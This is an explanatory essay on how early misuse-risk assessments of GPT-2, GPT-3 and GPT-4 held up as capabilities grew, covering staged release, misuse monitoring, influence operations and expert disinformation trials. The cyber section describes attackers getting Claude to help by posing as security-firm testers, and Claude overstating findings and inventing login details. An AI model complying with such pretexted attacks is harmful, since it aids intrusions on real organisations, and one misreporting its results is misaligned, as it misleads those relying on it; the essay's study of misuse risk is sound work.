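# How early misuse-risk assessments of language models aged as capabilities grew

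## What the early assessments were and how to judge them now

Early misuse-risk assessments of language models were studies, carried out between 2019 and 2023, that tested whether a person could deliberately use a model to cause harm. AI laboratories, think tanks and universities ran them, mostly on three OpenAI models: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. They mainly examined disinformation, computer hacking and biological weapons. Researchers repeatedly found that the models did some things badly. For example, a model's text became incoherent after a page or two, or a person had to discard the nonsense it produced. Some researchers worried less because of such limits, while others reported similar limits and remained worried. Models have improved greatly since then, so we can now check which reassurances were justified and how long they remained true.

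### From GPT-2 to the agents of 2026

A language model is a program that continues text. It estimates which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, reports that OpenAI trained the model only to predict the next word, using the text of 8 million web pages. Web pages contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a program that gets good at predicting them also picks up some ability to answer questions and summarise.

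A language model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion.

People can get a trained model to do a particular job by prompting it or fine-tuning it. Prompting means typing in an instruction, perhaps with some worked examples, and letting the model continue. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the job, typically thousands or more, which changes its parameters. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 only by prompting and left fine-tuning for later work. The weaknesses they reported are therefore those of a prompted GPT-3, and someone who fine-tuned it might have met fewer of them.

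The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, and text further back had no influence on what it wrote next. *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, lists a window of 1 million tokens for that 2026 model, almost 500 times as large.

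GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, though it repeated itself, switched topics for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. Users needed a few tries to get a good sample, but on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. GPT-3 could write news articles of several paragraphs that readers struggled to tell from human ones, but it still contradicted itself and drifted in long passages. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, at about the time companies began connecting models to web browsers and other tools. This led to the agents of 2026, which are models that run in a loop, use software, look at the result and continue for hours. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks.

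The "time horizon", a measure developed by the evaluation group METR, covers the whole period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to a review of METR's work on the site emptysqua.re, and that of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, was nearly two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026. That last figure is uncertain because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a human that long, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even at the low end, the horizon has grown more than 15,000-fold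 since GPT-2. METR built the scale on software tasks, and a long horizon doesn't measure danger, but growth this large makes a weakness observed in GPT-2 very poor evidence about today's models.

### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Older texts list the two smallest versions as having 117 and 345 million parameters because OpenAI had miscounted.

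This procedure got its name, staged release, only in May. MIT Technology Review described the May policy as a revision of the February decision. OpenAI had admitted in February that it was not sure it was doing the right thing.

The reasoning is that releasing a small version helps people decide about the next one up. If spammers ignore a model for three months after its publication, that is some evidence that they will ignore a slightly better one. In May OpenAI listed what it had weighed: how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human work this still took, how soon others would build the same thing, and what signs there were of real-world use. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but substantially less risky than the full model. By August OpenAI had grown more cautious, partly because surveys by its partners at Cornell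 University suggested that readers found the model's articles almost as credible as real ones. It still planned to publish the full model within a few months, and said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that, but didn't specify how bad either would have to be.

OpenAI listed five findings in November, but only two of them are reasons to publish. One was that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the model. The other was that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The remaining three findings were that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, as a team at the Middlebury Institute had shown, that software could not yet detect the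 model's text reliably enough, and that the study of bias needed standards. OpenAI hoped that publication would help researchers build better detectors, and it wanted to give other developers a complete test case. It also conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

The credibility argument only compares the full GPT-2 with a model half its size. GPT-3, which arrived the next year, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and the effect of such a jump can't be predicted from a gain of 0.19 points after one doubling. OpenAI allowed for this in the same post, warning that misuse would become more likely if the output of such models became more reliable and coherent. Comparing each model only with the one before it also makes it easy to miss the cumulative gain. The credibility score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter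 version to 6.91 for the full one, and the latest step accounted for less than a quarter of that rise.

Staged release also depends on other people's restraint, because a delay achieves little if someone else publishes first. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and treats coordination within that community as necessary for staged release.

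### Three questions about misuse

"Is this model dangerous?" is too vague a question to test. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) breaks it into three questions, labelled plausibility, performance and observed use. Sastry, of OpenAI, had helped run the human evaluations of GPT-3.

| Question | How researchers work on it | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: can the system do it at all? | Red teaming, in which people probe a model as an adversary would; automated probing by other models | Whether a better prompt, fine-tuning, tools or more attempts would have succeeded |
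| Performance: how well can it do it? | Fixed sets of test questions; laboratory, survey and field experiments; cost models; comparison with other tools | Whether volunteers and harmless stand-ins resemble real offenders and real targets |
| Observed use: do people use it for that? | Monitoring by the provider; investigations from public sources; journalism; databases of incidents | Whether use is going on in secret, or has simply not begun |

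The early expert trials of propaganda writing at Middlebury and Georgetown began as plausibility studies, as did the tests of hacking ability, though many of these trials and tests also graded quality. The Cornell surveys, the work on detecting machine-written text, the cost models and the controlled trials in biology all concern performance. OpenAI's monitoring of online forums concerns observed use.

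A single success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible, but a failed test is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the testers may not have got the model's best performance. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, elicitation being the effort that testers put into getting that performance. Nobody designs a model's abilities by hand, so people find them by trial and error and can miss some for a long time. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which putting the words "Take a deep breath" before a request improved the results. A tester who had not thought of that would have recorded a lower score and blamed the model. They propose a safety margin, in which testers should count a misuse as plausible if the model fails but comes close enough that fine-tuning or similar work could make it succeed.

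Much confusion comes from using evidence on one of these questions to answer another. Nobody had built a spam operation on GPT-2 by late 2019, but this lack of observed use does not show that GPT-2 was incapable of writing spam. Similarly, a red team that gets a model to produce one alarming answer has not shown that any criminal would bother with it. People who think hard about capabilities can also misjudge who will misuse them. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

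### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for one, with a model than without it. A model that accurately explains how a dangerous pathogen spreads adds little if an encyclopedia explains it too. If 30 of 100 volunteers complete a task with a search engine, and 40 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If the first group had been given no tools at all, the figure might have been much larger, but it would have meant much less, since real offenders have search engines.

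Marginal risk is the same idea applied to society. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow. Marginal risk also depends on defences. A model might give real uplift to someone writing phishing emails and yet add almost no marginal risk if existing filters catch the extra emails.

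Kapoor and colleagues laid out six steps for a complete analysis of misuse risk. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of the harm already happens, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then gives evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant the studies could not show on their own that open models had raised the risk. A study that doesn't measure what a model adds also can't show that it adds nothing.

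They also applied the steps to two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexually explicit images of real people made without consent, and low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in). The second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Checking whether that judgement still stands requires checking these assumptions, which concern the future and people other than the modelmakers.

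A claim of low marginal risk can go out of date even if its wording stays accurate, because the baseline for comparison changes. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that once models are as persuasive as the best human speakers, researchers may need to compare them with other models instead of with people. That is sensible for some purposes, but it can make a new model look harmless beside last year's even though both can do far more than a 2019 search engine.

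### Taking an assessment apart

An old assessment usually contains four things that readers tend to confuse. It reports a finding about the tested model, or about the world at the time. It also reports what the model could not do or did badly. The researchers may then infer a level of risk from these, and they may state what would have to stay the same for that inference to keep holding.

The inference drawn from a finding can become outdated, even though the finding itself does not. A copy of GPT-2 will still write about underwater fires, as it did in 2019. An inference that risk is low is a reassurance, and each reassurance gets one of four verdicts. It *held* if it is still true. It *expired* if it was true at the time but later developments made it false. It was *unsound when made* if the evidence did not support it even then, as when somebody tries a handful of prompts, fails, and concludes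 that the model cannot do the job. It is *untested* if nobody has ever put it to a fair test, as is common for claims about secretive groups.

Calling a reassurance expired does not criticize the people who gave it or prove that the harm has occurred. If the only reason for calm was that models wrote incoherently, and they now write coherently, that reason no longer applies. Showing that anyone has misused this ability still requires evidence of actual use.

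Many of the limits reported in early assessments were not meant as reassurances. OpenAI mentioned that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water in the same post that announced it would withhold the full model, so it plainly did not think such mistakes made the model safe. Brown and colleagues listed GPT-3's lapses of coherence as technical shortcomings for later researchers to fix. In discussing misuse, they called the model's ability to write several convincing paragraphs "a concerning milestone". The list of lapses therefore doesn't show that OpenAI underestimated GPT-3, because OpenAI never presented it as evidence that the model was safe.

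The same paper does contain a real reassurance, but it depends heavily on the models remaining unreliable. Brown and colleagues had been watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. After a burst of talk about misuse when GPT-2 first appeared, they saw fewer experiments and no successful deployments. Reliability was the limit. Even if a disinformation bot made sense 99% of the time, somebody would still have to read its output to catch the other 1%, which restricts how large the operation can grow. They inferred that the threat from actors of low and middling skill was "not immediate", but added in the same sentence that "significant improvements in reliability could change this".

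The judgement held up when read with its condition. It described the risk in 2020 and said that improvements in reliability might change it, and those improvements came. Brown and colleagues even expected researchers to eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more. Some of this success came from making a weak claim, since "could change this" is hard to get wrong. They also didn't say how reliable models would have to become before anyone should reassess the risk.

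Without its condition, the assessment is a flat claim that language models pose no immediate threat in the hands of ordinary criminals. That claim is out of date because it depended on models being unreliable, a weakness that those from GPT-4 onward progressively lost. A policymaker who repeated it in 2026 would be relying on the unreliability of a six-year-old system.

Leaving out the words about skill as well makes the sentence even worse. Brown and colleagues noted that state-backed groups do not usually discuss their operations in the open, and therefore consulted professional threat analysts about those groups separately. Forum posts are no evidence about such groups, so a general claim that nobody posed an immediate threat, based only on the forums, would have been unsound on the day the paper appeared.

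## Monitoring for misuse in the world

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019 partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The strength of that reason depends on where OpenAI had looked. AI companies and academics have since caught many people misusing more capable models, so we can compare the early lack of evidence with these later cases.

### Watching the forums, 2019 and 2020

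*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained how OpenAI monitored for misuse of GPT-2. The paper sorted potential misusers, whom it called threat actors, into three tiers. The lowest tier contained people with little skill and few resources, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier contained people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier contained advanced persistent threats, a computer security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as government hacking units.

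OpenAI then monitored people in the lower two tiers by reading websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, because such people often coordinate in public. It treated public discussion as an early sign of private development. It also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence.

They found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but found no code or instructions for doing it. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and only a few announced explicit plans. OpenAI thought that press coverage in February 2019 had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. By November, Solaiman and colleagues judged that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

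Programmers built bots that ran GPT-2 on Reddit and Discord, and shared them openly. Many malicious groups organised on those sites, so Solaiman and colleagues rated the potential for misuse as high. They still saw minimal immediate risk, because it takes time to turn such a bot into a complete malicious system.

OpenAI made no such claim about the top tier, which consisted of state-backed groups. It thought these groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. But these groups hide their work, and OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to monitoring them, which required specialists. Its monitoring was therefore most likely to detect the least capable actors.

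When OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-3 in 2020, it consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. The analysts had noticed no change since GPT-2's release in the kinds of operation that might benefit from a language model. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their content were at a very early stage. Both reasons could stop applying as the technology improved.

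### The misuse OpenAI found on its own service

OpenAI became much better able to monitor misuse in June 2020, when it began to offer GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive the reply. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with GPT-2 once they had downloaded it, but it could review what GPT-3 customers were doing, limit how much text they generated and end their access.

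OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had originally aimed its rules and detection systems at the dangers researchers had predicted, such as misleading political text and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. Much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common, and it admitted that it had taken longer to deal with misuse for which it had no clear policy.

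OpenAI also wrongly expected influence operations to use GPT-3 for long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier operations, so it capped the length of the model's output. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the caps made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts that amplify misleading content or make it look popular. This makes GPT-3's tendency to drift and contradict itself in long passages less reassuring, since a one-line comment is too short to drift.

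The reassurance about less skilled actors therefore no longer held by March 2022 at the latest. It was reasonable in 2019, when OpenAI checked the forums these actors used and found no working code. But promoting medical products by spam is the same kind of high-volume, low-yield operation that forum users were only discussing in 2019.

OpenAI's figure is a poor measure of harm, however. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that anyone studying observed misuse should ask exactly what people used the system for, who they were and how often they did it. OpenAI's 2022 account gives examples of the uses but almost no information about the users, and "hundreds" refers to attempts that OpenAI had stopped. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

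### Influence operations gained output but few readers

The best-documented case of propagandists adopting a language model is DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, using a nearly complete record of its posts. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. After that, they had a model rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that named GPT-3 and others that described the slant they had asked for, such as a cynical tone about NATO.

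After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this with the site's busier months, because output had dropped sharply just before the switch and using those weeks as the baseline would have exaggerated the gain. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as the old ones. Something else in the operation may have changed at the same time, so the model might not account for the whole increase.

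Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated DC Weekly's false story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. But the operation had carefully crafted that story, and Wack and colleagues think that the mass of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. So we know that a propagandist found a language model useful, but not whether it brought the site any readers.

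Even so, the threat analysts' 2020 advice was out of date by 2023. They had doubted that a language model would repay a large investment, but that investment was no longer necessary because an operator could rent a model and more than double a site's output within weeks.

Other operations produced more content but did not find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (30 May 2024) describes five that the company had removed from its services over three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and a commercial company in Israel ran the fifth. They used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in many languages, with fewer mistakes than their staff would have made alone. Some also generated replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular.

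OpenAI rated the five influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which grades impact from 1 to 6. None scored above 2, which means the material appeared on several platforms but did not spread into authentic communities. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that Meta's analysts had also not seen much amplification from real users for the fake news outlets run by Doppelganger, one of the two Russian operations.

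Some of these operations wrote about the 2024 Indian elections and about politics in Europe and the United States, so their failure to find readers is evidence that AI-written propaganda had little visible effect in that election year. This evidence is limited because OpenAI published it before the European and American votes and, as it conceded, does not always know how people distribute what its models write. The Breakout Scale also doesn't measure whether the few people who read a post changed their votes. OpenAI's statement that these five operations had not gained much of an audience has held up, but company reports of this kind don't test the broader claim that AI content did not affect the elections.

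By 2026 the operations had become cheaper and more automated, but most still struggled to find an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One person in Bangladesh, rotating through 29 accounts, used Anthropic's model Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural voters. Anthropic also linked a company in Istanbul to a commercial platform that ran about 1,000 fake accounts and targeted voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. It rated the Malaysian operation 2 on the Breakout Scale. It rated the Bangladeshi one 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels, but it found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience.

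Fake news sites have multiplied in the same way. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that vets news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI spam sites, up from 277 in June 2023. It also describes a political site that had wealthy backers but received almost no traffic.

OpenAI had partly foreseen this in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues noted that large platforms rely heavily on metadata to catch abuse, meaning information other than a post's words, such as how quickly someone wrote it, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. They took "some reassurance" from this, because better text generation would not be enough on its own to enable major use. That reassurance has largely *held* for covert operations. It has lasted better than the other reassurances because it didn't depend on GPT-2's limitations,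 although it does depend on platforms keeping up their defences.

Platform filtering offers no protection against propagandists who already have an audience. Anthropic described cases in which people used Claude to write for Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik. They did not need to get past a platform's filters to find readers, and at least one text Claude helped write aired in a live broadcast.

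### Computer attacks went from simple scripts to whole operations

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that state-affiliated groups, the top tier of threat actors, had started using commercial language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the company closed the accounts of five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and write simple scripts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) adds that the North Korean group had drafted messages probably meant to phish experts on the region, and that one of the Chinese groups had used the models much like a search engine.

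The companies had not found any significant attack that used the models they were monitoring. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools already allowed, and noted that earlier expert tests had found the same. However, the search began with the infrastructure of groups that Microsoft was already tracking, and Microsoft then passed what it found to OpenAI. The search would miss a group that Microsoft did not know about, or one that ran a downloaded model on its own machines.

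Nineteen months later, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

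Claude still frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it did not prevent a mostly autonomous one. OpenAI had pointed out in 2020 that even rare nonsense forces people to check a disinformation bot's output. This matters less here, because a spy who gets a false password can discard it and carry on. A model that is too unreliable to post in public without supervision may therefore still be reliable enough to break into a company.

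The reassuring assessment from February 2024 therefore no longer describes what attackers can get from commercial models. It may still be true of GPT-4 itself, because the later attackers used newer models.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of this period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their score measures how concerning the activity was, not how many attacks succeeded.

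They also found that technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of an actor's risk score, with a correlation of only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. This counts against the three tiers of 2019, which ranked people by their skill and resources and treated the less skilled as less dangerous. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A politically motivated hacker, some criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled people. In one case, criminals who appeared to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours. None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models.

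The espionage operator, which Anthropic linked to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that was detected until it no longer was. Part of the campaign was visible from outside Anthropic. In July 2026, Microsoft reported how the attackers reached guests through hotel WiFi. In one of the criminal cases, the attackers stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

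Many of the attackers' methods were old, such as phishing and using stolen login details, and ordinary precautions still help against them. Microsoft had already recommended multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, because it expected attackers to use AI mainly to improve their existing methods. Defenders therefore already know much of what to do, which is a reason not to panic. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and an attacker who can keep trying with little effort will find more of them.

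A lack of novel attacks is also a poor guide to the amount of misuse. In February 2024, Microsoft reported that it had seen no significant AI-enabled attacks and no particularly novel ones. The Russian operator of 2026 relied on phishing, a familiar technique, but stole hundreds of gigabytes of data.

### Why the early silence was weak evidence

Investigators see only some misuse, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that conclusions drawn from known cases will be biased if the missed cases differ systematically from them. Solaiman and colleagues said their findings did not rule out misuse by governments, so a claim that the quiet forums showed governments had no interest in GPT-2 would have been *unsound when made*. The threat analysts' observation in 2020 that state operations had not changed was better informed, but it remains *untested* because there is no public record of what state groups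 were trying in secret.

The later evidence also has gaps. Each company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who seem to have used models from both OpenAI and another American lab, so neither company could have seen everything they did. No company can monitor open models that attackers run on their own computers. Investigators could date DC Weekly's switch precisely partly because its operators carelessly published the model's notes, and more careful propagandists would have been harder to catch. However, Anthropic chooses the most notable and novel cases for its threat reports, so the typical misuser is probably less impressive than those reports suggest.

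A second problem is that people take time to adopt new tools. DC Weekly's operators launched the current version of their site in June 2021, a year after GPT-3 appeared, but did not switch to a language model until September 2023. For more than two years, an observer would have correctly seen that the site was not using AI, but would have learned almost nothing about whether AI could do the job. OpenAI had left about three months between releases of successive versions of GPT-2, which was long enough to catch the quickest abusers but far too short to show what slower ones would do.

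Goldstein and Sastry also argue that someone who had no use for one generation of models may adopt the next, either because it works better or because that person's aims have changed. So even a perfect record of who misused GPT-2 would have been a poor predictor of who would misuse GPT-4.

The third problem, which OpenAI itself identified in 2019, was that GPT-2 was hard to use. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that training and running such models required knowledge of machine learning, and that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages without a lot of human supervision. They saw that this created an incentive to build a public API for generating text in bulk. They compared such an API to the DeepFakes app, which let amateurs swap faces in videos, and to LOIC, a program that let unskilled people help knock websites offline. They called the API a substantial threat but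 said it was hard to predict when one would arrive.

Seven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI launched its own API, although it started with a small group of users and limited what they could do. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list, saying it was more confident of catching misuse. ChatGPT then let people use a model by typing a request. By 2026, 80% of the banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' analysis had misused Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's instructions.

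In 2019 OpenAI inferred from the forum users' poor grasp of machine learning that they were unlikely to carry out serious attacks. That inference was sensible until better interfaces removed the need for such knowledge.

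## Expert trials of the models' writing

Monitoring finds only people who have already tried to misuse a model. To learn what a competent propagandist could do with one, researchers gave models harmful writing tasks and judged the results. The Middlebury Institute tested extremist writing in 2019 and 2020, and Georgetown University tested disinformation in 2021. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The models wrote usable propaganda in these trials, but testers also reported that the models lost focus in long pieces, made things up and worked best when a person edited their output.

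### Extremist text from GPT-2 and GPT-3

The Middlebury team, based at the institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, collected four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. The researchers wanted to know whether each copy would stick to its ideology, but they had no good way to score ideology. Solaiman and colleagues report that, as proxies, the team listed the ten terms most distinctive of each copy's output and used software to sort the outputs by topic to see whether the groups matched the ideologies. The team concluded that fine-tuned copies could write "substantively consistent text".

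These proxies are weak measures of quality. A page of slogans in random order would contain the right vocabulary and end up in the right group despite being incoherent. The team planned to follow up with a closer linguistic analysis and a survey of readers.

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) reports that the team needed 10 to 12 hours to fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 to imitate the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters. They rented a modestly powered machine to match what a group without state backing could afford. The copy wrote in the tone and grammar of a manifesto whatever the prompt, and nobody could easily turn a white supremacist copy into an Islamist one. A propagandist who wanted a different ideology or format had to collect new texts and train again.

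GPT-3 removed this limit within a year of the full GPT-2's release. McGuffie and Newhouse used it through OpenAI's API without training it further. They put a few tweets, paragraphs or forum posts into the prompt, and GPT-3 wrote more like them. When they asked it about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret elite, without examples, it answered neutrally and mostly correctly. When the prompt began with three questions and a believer's answers, it answered the rest as a believer would. It could also write forum threads with several participants, manifestos in different styles, and Russian posts that were understandable but less grammatical than the English ones. To avoid picking only the best results, they published text from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

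The need for fine-tuning was the first reported limit to disappear. The time it took had never been much of an obstacle, since anyone can leave a rented machine running overnight. The larger change was in the skill required. To fine-tune GPT-2, a user had to assemble a dataset and run a training job, but with GPT-3 it was enough to paste in a few examples.

Access was still a barrier for extremists. GPT-3 ran only on large, expensive computers, and OpenAI decided who could use its copy. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's precautions strong and worried more about unregulated imitations, which they thought extremists would probably turn into an efficient weapon. Much better models than GPT-3 are now free to download, so that barrier has gone too. Their prediction about extremists goes beyond what they tested. They showed that GPT-3 could write the material, but left it to later studies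 to find out whether readers would believe it or be drawn in by it.

### Georgetown's six disinformation tasks

The broadest trial came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. Its researchers had access to GPT-3 for about half a year. They divided a disinformation campaign into six tasks and tested the model on each.

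| Task | What the researchers tried | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration: many short messages on one theme | They supplied tweets denying climate change and had GPT-3 write more | It excelled with little human involvement |
| Elaboration: a medium-length story from a short prompt | They supplied headlines from three newspapers, and a program guessed which paper each resulting article resembled | It did well, and fine-tuning made the results consistent |
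| Manipulation: rewriting news with a slant | They had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press stories to be strongly for or against something | It did reasonably well with little oversight, in a small study |
| Seeding: inventing conspiracy narratives | They had it write cryptic posts in the style of QAnon | It easily matched the style, but the effect on followers was unclear |
| Wedging: dividing people by group | They had it write messages aimed at people of a particular race or religion | A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages in minutes, some of them racist |
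| Persuasion: changing people's views | They showed short arguments on two foreign policy questions to survey respondents | Some respondents changed their positions |

The researchers graded these tasks in very different ways. They showed the persuasion messages to about 1,700 people, but relied largely on their own reading to judge the tweets about climate change. For the conspiracy posts, they could say only that the style was right. GPT-3 even mentioned Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton who features in QAnon stories, although nobody had typed her name, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). Vice reported that the researchers decided against testing the posts on the public for ethical reasons. They compared GPT-3's rewritten news stories with the originals, which scored higher for authenticity.

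The elaboration task shows how much a result can depend on the way testers use a model. The three newspapers were *The New York Times*, *The Epoch Times* and China's *Global Times*. When the researchers only prompted GPT-3 with a headline, it matched the style of *The New York Times* 52% of the time. Results improved greatly when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on newspaper articles. Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, said in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) that the fine-tuning took a fairly small dataset and half an hour of training.

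Someone who read only the GPT-3 result would have concluded that the technology of 2021 could not imitate a serious newspaper, even though an older and much smaller model could already do so after half an hour's training. The grading program also measured only style, so an article could sound like *The New York Times* to it and still be confused or wrong.

### The need for an editor

CSET's researchers did most of their best work in what they called a human-machine team, in which a person writes a prompt, keeps the model's good results, and changes the prompt to get more like them. Micah Musser, another of the researchers, told Breaking Defense that quick rounds of this gave better results than leaving the model to write alone.

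In one example, GPT-3 wrote a news article about a June 2020 protest in Lafayette Park, Washington, and called the president "Mayor Trump". The error would have shown any attentive American reader that a machine had written the article, but a person could fix it in a second. After the team removed such errors, most of its colleagues had difficulty telling whether a human or a machine had written the article.

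The researchers also found that GPT-3's writing became less focused as texts got longer. Musser told SC Media, a computer security news site, that people who could still recognise GPT-3's writing usually did so because a long piece had drifted off topic. Musser added that this mattered little to anyone who just wanted to flood Twitter.

CSET made the same argument about the drawbacks in general, writing that GPT-3's lack of focus and its tendency towards extreme views were "less significant when creating content for disinformation campaigns". Propagandists often want invented claims, which would be a failure in work such as accounting. QAnon posts are vague and sometimes make no sense, so a model's self-contradictions would not stand out among them.

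CSET did not present the limits it reported as reassurance. It called its results "a low-end estimate" because a real adversary might have more money and technical skill, and would have no ethical scruples. The experiment with fine-tuned GPT-2 supports this, since half an hour of additional effort had already raised the estimate for one task.

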